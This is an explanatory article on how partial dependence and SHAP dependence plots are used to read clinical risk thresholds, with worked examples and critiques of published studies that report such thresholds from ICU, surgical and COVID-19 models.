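# Finding clinical thresholds with partial dependence and SHAP dependence plots, and telling real thresholds from spurious ones

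## What do partial dependence and SHAP dependence plots show?

A clinical risk model uses features of a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death within a year or kidney failure within four. Some risk models are formulas short enough for a doctor to work through on paper, but others combine thousands of small decision rules, and nobody can tell by reading the rules how the predicted risk depends on blood pressure. Partial dependence (PD) plots and SHAP dependence plots show this relationship. Both put one feature on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the model's average prediction in a PD plot, and the feature's contribution to each patient's prediction in a SHAP dependence plot.

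Clinical researchers use these plots to look for thresholds. If predicted risk stays flat up to some value of a blood test and climbs after it, that value looks like the point where patients' risk starts to rise. The change can be a jump (a sudden change in the level of risk) or a bend (a change in its slope). But the plots show a model's predictions, which may differ from patients' actual risk. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the PD curve of a fitted model from the PD curve of the true relation between features and outcome. Computing the fitted model's curve requires no assumptions, but treating it as the true curve requires several. When those assumptions fail, the plot can show a spurious threshold, which is a value that looks like a threshold although patients' risk has no jump or bend there.

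### Probability and log-odds

Many risk models do their arithmetic in log-odds and convert to a probability at the end. An outcome with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical studies, sets the log-odds equal to a weighted sum of the features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots$$

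*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) points out that clinicians find the model easy to interpret because raising feature $x_1$ by one unit always adds the same amount, $a_1$. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies every patient's odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on where the patient starts. A patient at log-odds of −3 goes from 4.7% to 11.9%, and a patient at −1 goes from 27% to 50%.

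The choice between a log-odds and a probability scale can change the shape of a curve. Ponce-Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Practical guide to SHAP analysis*, fitted a logistic regression to simulated data and plotted the same feature on both scales. The points formed a straight line in log-odds but a curve in probability. A bend on a probability plot can therefore come solely from converting log-odds to probability, so a reader needs to know the unit of the vertical axis before interpreting the shape.

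### Tree ensembles and additive models

A decision tree sorts patients into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether systolic blood pressure is at least 140 mmHg, and gives everyone in the same group the same prediction. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages trees grown on different random samples of the patients. Gradient boosting, which XGBoost implements, adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Each tree's predictions change in steps, so the ensemble's do too, though adding trees makes the steps finer. Friedman (2001) introduced gradient boosting in *Greedy function approximation* and noted that the method imposes no smoothness and can accommodate arbitrarily sharp jumps.

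A generalized additive model (GAM) fits a curve for each feature and adds the curves' values to a constant: $f(x) = b + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots$ A given blood pressure therefore contributes the same amount at age 40 as at age 80, and a paper can show the blood pressure curve directly, without a separate explanation method. A boosted ensemble is also additive if each tree splits only once, because no tree can then combine two features.

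### Partial dependence, by hand

Friedman proposed the PD plot in the same 2001 paper. His own examples were not medical: Friedman plotted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets against other chemicals, and the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers against their age and education. The recipe is short. Pick a feature $j$ and a value $v$. Give every patient that value, leave all their other features as recorded, run the model on each of these altered patients and average the results:

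$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\, x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}$ is patient $i$'s values for every feature except $j$. Repeating the calculation over a grid of values of feature $j$ traces the curve.

This example uses four invented patients and an invented model with two features. The model starts at log-odds of −3, adds 2 if the patient is 65 or older, and adds 1 if systolic blood pressure is 140 mmHg or higher.

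| Patient | Age | Systolic pressure | Prediction as recorded | Prediction at 120 mmHg | Prediction at 160 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 118 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Ben | 50 | 150 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Clara | 70 | 130 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| David | 75 | 165 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | | | −1.5 | −2 | −1 |

The partial dependence is −2 at every value below 140 mmHg and −1 at every value from 140 mmHg up, so the curve is flat except for a jump of 1 at 140 mmHg.

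Ben's recorded pressure is 150, and the table contains a prediction for him at 120. That prediction is the formula's output for a changed input, not a forecast of what would happen to Ben if a drug lowered his pressure by 30 mmHg. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, their primer for clinical researchers, that these methods describe associations a predictive model has learned, not causes. Some altered patients may also have combinations of values that never occur in life. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce this problem by using only patients whose values lie near each point.

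### One curve per patient

Each row of the table is a small curve. Ana's, for example, gives her prediction at 120 and at 160, with her age held at 45. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named such a curve an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve and proposed drawing all of them on one plot. The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves, shown in the bottom row of the table. Friedman had already suggested drawing a few single-patient curves to check how well the average represents them.

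In the invented model, all four ICE curves jump by 1 at 140 mmHg. They differ only in height, as ICE curves from an additive model always do. If raised blood pressure instead adds 1.5 for patients under 65 and 0.5 for older patients, blood pressure and age interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The predictions at 120 mmHg are still −3, −3, −1 and −1, but at 160 they become −1.5, −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The averages are still −2 and −1, so both models have the same PD curve even though only the second has an interaction.

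Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome falls with a feature, at a slope of −5, when a second feature is negative, and rises at a slope of +5 otherwise. A boosted tree model fit this pattern well, yet its PD curve was nearly flat, as if the feature hardly mattered. The ICE curves showed one group rising and another falling.

Padmanabhan and colleagues give a milder example from clinical data. They fitted a random forest to 1,189 records from a public heart-disease dataset and examined ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise that suggests poor blood supply to the heart muscle. The PD curve climbs steeply beyond 2 mm and levels off above 3 mm. Some of the individual (ICE) curves are U-shaped and others only rise, so the average describes many of these people poorly. Some of this variation may be noise, because the demonstration used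 no separate test data and their primer lists overfitting as one reason ICE curves diverge.

### From Shapley values to SHAP values

SHAP values come from the game theory problem of how to fairly divide a payout among players who earned it together. Ponce-Bobadilla and colleagues illustrate the solution with three drugs. Given alone, drugs A, B and C produce response rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all three together produce 90%. Drug A adds 40 percentage points if it is given first, 20 if it is added to B, 5 if it is added to C, and 10 if it is added to B and C together. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule averages these additions over every order in which the drugs could be added. A is first in a third of the orders, last in a third, second after B in a sixth, and second after C in a sixth, so its share is 20.8 points. B's share is 33.3 and C's is 35.8, and the three shares add up to 90 before rounding.

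To explain a prediction, replace the drugs by features and the response rate by the model's output for one patient. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko did so in 2010, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee made the idea popular in 2017 under the name SHAP. For a model with $p$ features the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $j$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $j$. The quantity $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ have this patient's values and a set of reference patients, the background data, supplies the rest. With a single feature in $S$, $v(S)$ is simply the PD at the patient's value. The SHAP values of one patient always account for the whole prediction:

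$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_p$$

with $\phi_0$ the average prediction over the background data.

Ben's SHAP values can be calculated for the model with the interaction, using all four patients as background. If neither of his features is known, the estimate is the average prediction, −1.5. Knowing only his blood pressure gives −1. Knowing only his age gives −2.25, halfway between the model's predictions for younger patients with low pressure (−3) and high pressure (−1.5). Knowing both gives his actual prediction, −1.5. Blood pressure therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes after age, so its SHAP value is the mean, 0.625. The SHAP value for age is −0.625. The two values cancel, so Ben's prediction equals the average.

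Software does not always compute $v(S)$ this way. XGBoost and LightGBM, another popular program, use the path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree ensembles. This variant estimates the averages from the number of training patients who passed down each branch of the trees. Liu and colleagues proved that when features are correlated, it can give different SHAP values to two trees whose predictions are identical everywhere, and that more data does not necessarily fix this. A paper that reports a SHAP plot should therefore name the variant it used.

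### The SHAP dependence plot and its scatter

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced the SHAP dependence plot as a richer alternative to the PD plot. It has one dot per patient, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For the four invented patients the heights of the dots are these:

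| Patient | Systolic pressure | SHAP value, additive model | SHAP value, model with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 118 | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| Clara | 130 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Ben | 150 | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| David | 165 | +0.5 | +0.375 |

In the additive model, the dots lie on two horizontal lines. In the model with the interaction, Ben's dot is higher than David's because their ages differ. Both have raised pressure, and the model treats 150 and 165 mmHg the same. With thousands of patients, such differences in height turn the curve into a band, and the vertical scatter within the band indicates an interaction.

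Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, worked out exactly what the scatter contains. They split any prediction into a constant $m_0$, a main effect $m_k$ for each feature, an interaction term $m_{kj}$ for each pair, and so on for larger groups. In these terms

$$\mathrm{PD}_k = m_0 + m_k, \qquad \phi_k = m_k + \tfrac12\sum_j m_{kj} + \dots$$

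where a term shared by three features enters with a weight of one third, and so on. A PD curve leaves interactions out. A SHAP value mixes them in, each at a fraction of its size. For Ben the main effect of raised pressure is 0.5 and the interaction with his age is 0.25, and half of the interaction goes to blood pressure, which gives 0.625 once more.

Because of this halving, reading subgroup effects directly off the dots understates how much they differ in the model. Moving from low to high pressure raises the prediction by 1.5 for the younger patients and by 0.5 for the older ones, a difference of 1. The corresponding SHAP values rise by 1.25 and 0.75, a difference of 0.5. A main effect and an interaction can also cancel. In a two-feature example from Hiabu and colleagues, a main effect of 0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4 give a person a SHAP value of 0 for a feature that affects the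 model's prediction.

Researchers disagree about which plot to prefer. Nohara and colleagues drew both for the same model of 1,534 stroke patients in a Japanese hospital and found that a line through the mean SHAP values nearly matched the PD curve. They call the SHAP plot more informative because it also shows the variation between patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend PD plots, and advise against SHAP, for showing the general relation between a variable and predicted risk. Liu and colleagues prefer to estimate all the terms of the decomposition because neither plot describes the model completely. For finding thresholds, it seems sensible to use at least the PD curve with its ICE curves, or the SHAP plot with its dots colored by a second feature, because an average curve alone can show a jump at a value where only half of the patients have one.

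### When the two plots are the same plot

In an additive model the choice does not matter. Write the model as $f(x) = g(x_j) + h(\text{other features})$. Setting feature $j$ to $v$ for everyone gives $\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = g(v) + \bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over the patients. For the SHAP value, consider what happens when feature $j$ joins any set $S$. Before it joins, the background data supply the average $\bar g$; afterwards the patient's own $g(x_j)$ takes its place; and nothing else changes. The addition is $g(x_j) - \bar g$ in every order, so the average over orders is the same number:

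$$\phi_j = g(x_j) - \bar g = \mathrm{PD}_j(x_j) - \overline{\mathrm{PD}_j}$$

The SHAP curve is the PD curve, moved up or down until its mean over the background patients is zero. In the four-patient example, PD values of −2 and −1 have a mean of −1.5, and subtracting it gives the −0.5 and +0.5 of the table. (The background data thus decide where zero lies, and a crossing of zero need not mark any change in risk.)

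Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved that an additive feature's SHAP values match its PD curve, up to a vertical shift, for boosted trees under both variants of TreeSHAP. This holds even if the other features interact among themselves. Mayer checked the result on 82,017 synthetic insurance claims, using a model that kept two features additive. The SHAP dots for those two ran exactly parallel to the PD curves, while the dots for the other features scattered. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) reports a similar check for GAMs, in which the SHAP values fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves the converse, that SHAP values fully represent a model only if it contains no interactions.

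The match holds on the scale where the model is additive, which is log-odds for the invented model. On that scale, every ICE curve jumps by 1. In probability, the same jump is about 7 percentage points for Ana and Ben and 23 for Clara and David, so the curves are no longer parallel, and SHAP values scatter when they are computed in probability.

If a model is additive or nearly so, its PD and SHAP plots must agree because they show the same curve, and an error in the model will appear in both. Agreement between the plots is therefore limited evidence that a threshold is real, though papers sometimes present two plots with the same threshold as if each confirmed the other.

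### Blood pressure between 120 and 140

The best-known early threshold reading comes from the inventors of the SHAP dependence plot. Their 2018 paper showed a plot for systolic blood pressure in 9,932 Americans from NHANES I, a national health survey of the early 1970s. Researchers followed the participants for up to 20 years. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020) extended the analysis to 14,407 participants and 79 features. Its boosted tree model predicts the hazard of death, the rate at which people die at a given time. The SHAP values are in log-hazard, which behaves much like log-odds.

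They report that the plot reproduces the known inflection point of blood-pressure risk between 120 and 140 mmHg. This is what we call a bend, with risk changing little below that range and rising above it. The dots also scatter widely. At 180 mmHg, SHAP values run from 0.2 to 0.6, so the same reading multiplies the predicted death rate by about 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the person. Coloring the dots by age shows that age explains most of the spread, with younger people having larger values. In a model of 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, the risk of kidney failure similarly began to rise at about 125 mmHg.

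This is good evidence that a flexible model can recover a familiar pattern without being told to look for it, but it is a weak measurement of a threshold. The range is 20 mmHg wide, and the authors read it from the plot and gave no margin of error. They judged it correct because it agreed with a value already in the literature. Later users of the method have often had no such value to compare with.

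### Risk thresholds and action thresholds

A risk threshold is a feature value at which the risk of an outcome changes in level or slope. An action threshold is a feature value at which starting or changing treatment does more good than harm. The blood-pressure plot is about risk thresholds. To find an action threshold, researchers have to compare people who receive the treatment with similar people who do not, and weigh the benefit against the side effects. Neither kind of threshold implies the other. Risk can rise smoothly, with no jump or bend, while a drug's benefit starts to exceed its harm at a particular value. Risk can also jump at a value where no available treatment changes the outcome.

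Lundberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with the SPRINT trial, which randomly assigned patients to treatment aiming for a systolic pressure below 120 mmHg or below 140 mmHg. Patients given the lower target had less cardiovascular disease, but the trial found no difference between the groups in how fast chronic kidney disease progressed. On the plot for kidney patients, the predicted risk of kidney failure starts to climb at about 125 mmHg, between the two targets. Anyone who took that value as a treatment threshold would have expected the lower target to protect the kidneys.

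## How do clinical researchers read thresholds from these plots?

Lundberg and colleagues read a range 20 mmHg wide from their blood-pressure plot. Many later papers give a single number, and to get one a researcher needs a rule for picking a point on the curve. Published studies use four:

- zero crossing: the feature value at which SHAP values change sign
- steepest rise: the value at which the curve jumps or climbs fastest
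- start of the plateau: the value beyond which the curve stops climbing
- risk level: the value at which the PD curve passes a predicted risk that the researchers have chosen, such as 0.5%

Some authors state their rule for reading thresholds, while others leave readers to infer it from phrases such as "rises sharply". A few apply different rules to different features in the same paper.

### One curve, several thresholds

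An invented curve shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that the feature is respiratory rate in breaths per minute, that the outcome is death, and that the SHAP values (in log-odds) follow

$$s(x) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(x-30)/4}} - 0.5$$

The curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid. It lies near −0.5 at low rates, climbs through the twenties and thirties, and levels off near 1.5.

The SHAP value is zero when the exponential term equals 3, which gives $x = 30 - 4\ln 3$, or about 25.6. The slope is greatest at 30, the midpoint of the rise. The curve never flattens completely, so the plateau rule needs a convention. If the plateau starts where the curve has completed 90% of its rise, the threshold is $30 + 4\ln 9$, or about 38.8. Under the risk-level rule, the threshold depends on the chosen level. On this scale, respiratory rate doubles the predicted odds of death where the SHAP value is $\ln 2$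 and triples them where it is $\ln 3$.

| Rule | Point on the curve | Threshold (breaths per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero crossing | SHAP value of 0 | 25.6 |
| Steepest rise | Greatest slope | 30.0 |
| Risk level, odds doubled | SHAP value of 0.69 | 31.6 |
| Risk level, odds tripled | SHAP value of 1.10 | 35.5 |
| Start of the plateau | 90% of the rise complete | 38.8 |

A patient taking 28 breaths a minute is over the threshold by the zero crossing and under it by every other rule. The thresholds span 13 breaths per minute, and risk does not change suddenly at any of them. The rules converge when the rise is abrupt: with 0.5 in place of 4 in the exponent, they give 29.5 for the zero crossing, 30 for the steepest point and 31.1 for the plateau. If the rules give widely different values for one S-shaped curve, the rise is gradual and a single number describes it poorly. (A change of background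 data also moves the zero crossing, but neither the steepest point nor the plateau.)

Curves like this are common. In *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) fitted a straight line, a parabola and a sigmoid to the SHAP values of 51 continuous features from XGBoost models of five biomedical datasets. The sigmoid fitted best for 39 features, though they tried only those three shapes. A good fit can also hide differences between subgroups. In one dataset, the SHAP values for waist circumference followed a sigmoid overall, but men and women had different sigmoids when plotted separately.

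### Alarms set where SHAP values are zero

Intensive-care monitors sound an alarm when a reading leaves a preset range. In *Using Explainable Machine Learning to Improve Intensive Care Unit Alarm Systems*, González-Nóvoa, Busto and colleagues (2021) proposed taking the limits of that range from SHAP plots. They used data on 36,693 adults from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided the patients into four age groups and trained a separate XGBoost model for each group to predict death in intensive care. Almost all of the 129 features were summaries of the first 24 hours, such as the highest, lowest or mean value of a measurement.

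The researchers set the alarm threshold at the feature value where its SHAP value is zero, because a positive SHAP value raises the predicted risk of death and a negative one lowers it. They applied this rule to the three most important features in each age group. Several of these features come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness whose motor part runs from 1 to 6 and whose eye part runs from 1 to 4.

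| Age group | Patients who died | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 45 | 4.6% | highest motor score 6; mean motor score 4.2; mean respiratory rate 24 per minute |
| 45 to 65 | 6.2% | mean motor score 3.8; standard deviation of motor score 1; mean eye score 2.5 |
| 65 to 85 | 9.4% | urine output 1,000 mL; mean respiratory rate 18 per minute; mean eye score 2.8 |
| Over 85 | 13.0% | urine output 1,000 mL; mean eye score 2.6; lowest systolic pressure 80 mmHg |

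González-Nóvoa and colleagues conclude from the differences between groups that alarms should depend on age. The clearest difference is in respiratory rate, where the threshold is 24 breaths a minute for the younger group and 18 for the older, so a rate of 20 would set off the alarm for a 70-year-old but not for a 30-year-old. However, a SHAP value of zero represents each model's own average prediction, and the older group died twice as often. Part of the gap between 24 and 18 may therefore come from the different averages rather than from a difference in how respiratory rate relates to death.

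Alarms also respond to the current reading, whereas the model was trained on averages over a day. A patient who averages 24 breaths a minute over 24 hours is probably in more trouble than one who briefly reaches 24 after a coughing fit. A standard deviation describes variation across readings, so a single reading can't be compared with its threshold. A threshold of 6 for the highest motor score only identifies patients who never reached the top of the scale. The researchers measured how well their models predicted death, but they did not test whether alarms at these values would catch more deteriorating patients or produce fewer false alarms.

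They also call their SHAP plots "partial dependence plots", a common mix-up that a glance at the vertical axis usually clears up.

### Drawing a line through the dots

A SHAP dependence plot often has no single zero crossing because the dots scatter, with some patients above zero and others below over a range of feature values. González-Nóvoa and colleagues report no smoothing. Other researchers first draw a smooth curve through the dots, often with loess, which fits a simple curve around each feature value and gives nearby dots the most weight.

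Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating non-linear thresholds and synergistic interactions in the comorbidity of preoperative insomnia*, read thresholds this way from an XGBoost model of 542 surgical patients at one Chinese hospital. The model's outcome was having both insomnia before surgery and agitation on waking from anesthesia. Their loess curve for melatonin, a hormone involved in sleep, crossed zero at about 15 pg/mL. For the stress hormone cortisol, they cite both a sharp rise and a zero crossing at about 400 nmol/L. They caution that the small dips at the ends of several curves are probably artifacts of smoothing where there are few patients.

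Their remaining example, a questionnaire score for insomnia, is unusually informative because the data contain a jump at a known score. The researchers defined insomnia as a score of 8 or more, and insomnia is half of the outcome. So none of the 191 patients who scored below 8 could have the outcome, while 212 of the 351 who scored 8 or more (60%) did. Using the zero-crossing rule, the researchers put the threshold at about 12 in one passage and 12 to 13 in another, and in the conclusion they refer to scores above 13. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score is both a predictor and part of the diagnosis, and advise caution. The example shows that a zero crossing can lie well away from a known jump. Loess also makes such a jump harder to see because it blends the patients on either side of it.

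The zero-crossing rule also produces thresholds very easily. In *An interpretable multimodal model for early prediction of delayed hematoma progression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 799 patients with a bruised frontal lobe and predicted whether the bleeding would grow. They list values at which predicted risk increases for all ten predictors, apparently based on the sign of the SHAP values. The list includes a coma score below 14, a first scan less than 18 hours after the injury, and a mean hematoma density either below 64 or above 72. They used a type of support vector machine whose predictions vary smoothly, so none of these values can mark a jump in the model's predictions.

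### Sharp rises and plateaus

Ren, Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *Mortality prediction in ICU Using a Stacked Ensemble Model*, looked for the value at which a patient's risk "suddenly changes". Their data, from a public competition, covered 91,713 intensive-care stays, 7,915 of which ended in death. Their stacked ensemble combines the predictions of several models, including logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. But they used a software package made for XGBoost for the SHAP analysis, so the plots evidently describe only that component, not the full ensemble.

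Ren and colleagues report two values from one curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Risk changes above 10 mmol/L, and SHAP values stop rising at 30 mmol/L, so a reader could take either as the threshold. They also report changes at a lowest heart rate below 75 per minute and a lowest oxygen saturation below 90%. They call the changes significant but describe no test for them. Another threshold, a value below 480, is for a feature that records the admission diagnosis as a code number. These numbers are labels, so a cut at 480 separates groups of diagnoses rather than levels of a measurement.

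In *Explainable machine learning-based mortality risk stratification for older adults with COVID-19*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a LightGBM model on 2,393 patients aged 50 or over and drew SHAP and PD plots. They report that the risk of death "surged" when C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, exceeded 100 mg/L, or when D-dimer, a marker of clotting, exceeded 5 to 10 μg/mL. The upper end of the D-dimer range is twice the lower end, which fits a gradual rise better than a surge at one value.

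*Explainable machine learning to predict immunotherapy outcomes in metastatic renal cell carcinoma* (Rebuzzi, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) uses data from far fewer patients, 571 people with kidney cancer treated with the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. The researchers modeled survival with a random survival forest, a random forest adapted to predict time until death. In the SHAP plot for hemoglobin, they saw a threshold at 11 g/dL, with better predicted survival above it. The plot shows the 114 patients in the test set, but 32 of them had no hemoglobin measurement, so the researchers estimated it from their other data. That leaves only 82 measured values, spread over the whole range, for locating a change by eye.

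The same paper also directly compares survival between patients with hemoglobin above and below 12 g/dL. The difference was not significant in either the test set or a group of 57 patients from another hospital. This does not refute a threshold at 11 g/dL, because the comparison used a different cutoff and the groups were small, but the plot remains the only evidence for that threshold.

### Crossing a chosen level of risk

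The risk-level rule differs from the others because it uses a risk level that comes from outside the plot. In *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty*, King, Joachim and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost on 234,252 Americans who had a hip or knee replaced, of whom 0.57% died within a year. Their PD curve for age gives a predicted risk of 0.37% at 60, 0.46% at 70, 0.69% at 75, 0.93% at 80 and 1.91% at 85. It crosses 0.500% at 71.1 years and 0.767% at 79.0 years.

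The ages 71.1 and 79.0 depend on the two risk levels, and neither is a special point on the curve. Predicted risk rises by a nearly constant 0.05 percentage points per year between 70 and 80, then about four times as fast between 80 and 85. The steepest-rise rule would therefore have put the threshold above 80.

King and colleagues chose the 0.500% level by net benefit, a score that adds credit for each death a cutoff correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each survivor it flags. They searched cutoffs from 0.5% to 10% and found the highest net benefit, 0.00245, at 0.5%, the lowest cutoff in the search. They also report how many deaths and survivors a cutoff of 0.235% would flag, and those figures give a higher net benefit, about 0.0036. A search that started lower would therefore have produced a lower level, and with it a younger age.

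King and colleagues got the 0.767% level by averaging, over five subsets of the data, the cutoff that maximized the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). The standard deviation between subsets was 0.275 percentage points. Lowering the level by one standard deviation moves the crossing from 79.0 years to about 71, and raising it by one moves the crossing to somewhere between 80 and 85, so reporting the age to one decimal place overstates its precision.

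Predicted risk also crossed 0.767% for three blood tests: creatinine, a measure of kidney function, at 1.5 mg/dL; hemoglobin at 10.6 g/dL; and the blood protein albumin at 3.5 g/dL. The hemoglobin threshold is better supported than the age thresholds, because predicted risk falls from 1.13% to 0.58% between 10 and 11 g/dL. Any risk level between those two percentages gives nearly the same threshold, and so does the steepest-rise rule. The researchers are inconsistent about systolic pressure, writing that the curve stays below 0.767% throughout but reporting a peak of 0.865% at 105 mmHg.

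### How often researchers test what they read

Most papers that use SHAP don't identify a threshold. Kim and colleagues searched PubMed for papers from the first week of April 2024 with both "SHAP" and "machine learning" in the title or abstract. They found 38 and could obtain 33. Of those 33, 85% included a summary plot, which ranks the features and shows the spread of SHAP values for each. But 82% had no dependence plot, and most of the six papers with one plotted a single feature without showing how a second feature alters its effect.

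Only one of the 33 papers applied statistics to its SHAP values, and it did so to group patients, not to check a result. Most of the papers that showed only some features picked an arbitrary round number, such as 10 or 20, and 15% used a formal selection method.

One week is a small sample, and it includes papers without patients, such as one on predicting streamflow. Practice may also have changed since 2024. But Kim and colleagues found no paper that tested a SHAP result, which fits how researchers obtained most of the values above, by looking at the plot and writing down a number. Kim and colleagues wrote the CLE-SH software to add statistical tests at this stage, though they intend it for exploring data, not for final confirmation.

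### Cutoffs, inflection points and targets

Researchers describe similar readings in very different language. The title of the COVID-19 paper includes the phrase "dose-threshold effects", and its abstract presents the values for C-reactive protein and D-dimer without qualification. Zhao and colleagues write of "predictive cutoffs" and "potential clinical thresholds", and state that SHAP values show statistical associations, not causes. Yet they suggest that removing the breathing tube 15 to 25 minutes after surgery, the low part of a U-shaped SHAP curve, could serve as "a concrete operational target". The median time was 16 or 17 minutes in all four of their patient groups, so the evidence for this target comes from the shape of the plot.

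Jiang and colleagues are more careful, calling their ten sets of values exploratory and "hypothesis-generating" and saying that nobody has validated them biologically or clinically.

The most detailed warnings come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*. They used MIMIC-IV data and an XGBoost model to predict death within 28 days among 11,468 people aged 60 or over with kidney injury caused by sepsis. They report that SHAP values for age tend to change sign at 78, and that those for blood lactate rise sharply at about 2 mmol/L. They call these "model-derived risk inflection points" and say that clinicians should not treat them as thresholds for intervention or as treatment targets. They add that the age value is not a strict cutoff for individuals, and one of their examples is an 85-year-old whose age lowered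 the predicted risk (SHAP value −0.273).

The third value is an arterial oxygen pressure of about 200 mmHg, below which predicted risk is higher. A healthy person breathing ordinary air has a pressure of roughly 75 to 100 mmHg, so a doctor who used 200 as a target would give extra oxygen to people whose levels are normal. Zhang and colleagues advise against using it as a target without a prospective study.

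There is also reason to doubt the bends themselves. On patients held out from the same database, the XGBoost model ranked a patient who died above one who survived 73% of the time, compared with 75% for logistic regression, which allows no bends in log-odds. XGBoost did much better than logistic regression on 257 patients from a Chinese hospital (92% against 77%), but the researchers regard that result as less stable because the group was small.

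Researchers sometimes word a threshold cautiously but still base treatment advice on it. King and colleagues describe their blood-test values as "model-derived markers of limited reserve rather than hard contraindications", but in the preceding sentence they write that for older patients beyond any one of those values, elective joint replacement "would be difficult to justify" without first trying to improve the patient's condition. A surgeon who followed that advice would be using 10.6 g/dL of hemoglobin as an action threshold, although the study did not compare patients who were treated for anemia before surgery with patients who were not.

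## What does the point where SHAP values cross zero mean?

Researchers still report zero crossings as thresholds. *Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning* (2026), for example, identifies points where a smoothed SHAP curve crosses zero and interprets them as values beyond which "a predictor exerts a qualitatively different or stronger effect" on risk. But the location of zero depends on the background data, so the predictor's effect need not change at the crossing. Even when a model's risk rises in a straight line, with no jump or bend, the SHAP curve can cross zero.

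### Straight-line risk

Take the linear model $f(x) = b + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_px_p$, which is a logistic regression if $f$ is in log-odds. Suppose the SHAP values are marginal, meaning that the background patients supply the absent features whatever the known features are. A linear model is additive, so a feature's SHAP value is its curve, $a_jx_j$, minus the curve's average, $a_j\bar x_j$, where $\bar x_j$ is the mean of feature $j$ in the background data:

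$$\phi_j = a_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$$

Unless $a_j$ is zero, this is zero only at the feature's mean. Lundberg and Lee gave the formula in the paper that introduced SHAP, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and noted that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had found it earlier. They assumed independent features, as did Aas, Jullum and Løland, who proved the formula in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). Chen, Janizek and colleagues note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that marginal SHAP values follow the same formula when features are correlated.

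The slope $a_j$ does not affect where the SHAP values cross zero. They cross at the feature's mean whether the feature strongly affects risk or has a tiny slope that comes from noise.

Blood lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen. Suppose that each extra mmol/L adds 0.4 to the log-odds of death, both on a general ward and in an intensive care unit. The mean lactate is 1.5 mmol/L on the ward and 3.0 mmol/L in intensive care, and each place computes SHAP values using its own patients as the background data.

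| Lactate (mmol/L) | SHAP value, ward | SHAP value, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3.0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 4.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 |

The zero-crossing rule gives a threshold of 1.5 on the ward and 3.0 in intensive care. A reader might conclude that critically ill patients tolerate more lactate before their risk rises. In fact each extra mmol/L multiplies the odds of death by about 1.5 in both places, whether lactate goes from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4. The two columns differ by 0.6 in every row, which is the slope times the difference between the means. (The alarm thresholds that González-Nóvoa and colleagues set for different age groups may partly track group averages in the same way.)

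A mean can also lie where there are hardly any patients. If nine patients have a lactate of 1.0 and a tenth has 11.0, the mean is 2.0, and so is the apparent threshold. If the tenth patient's lactate is 21.0 instead, the apparent threshold moves to 3.0.

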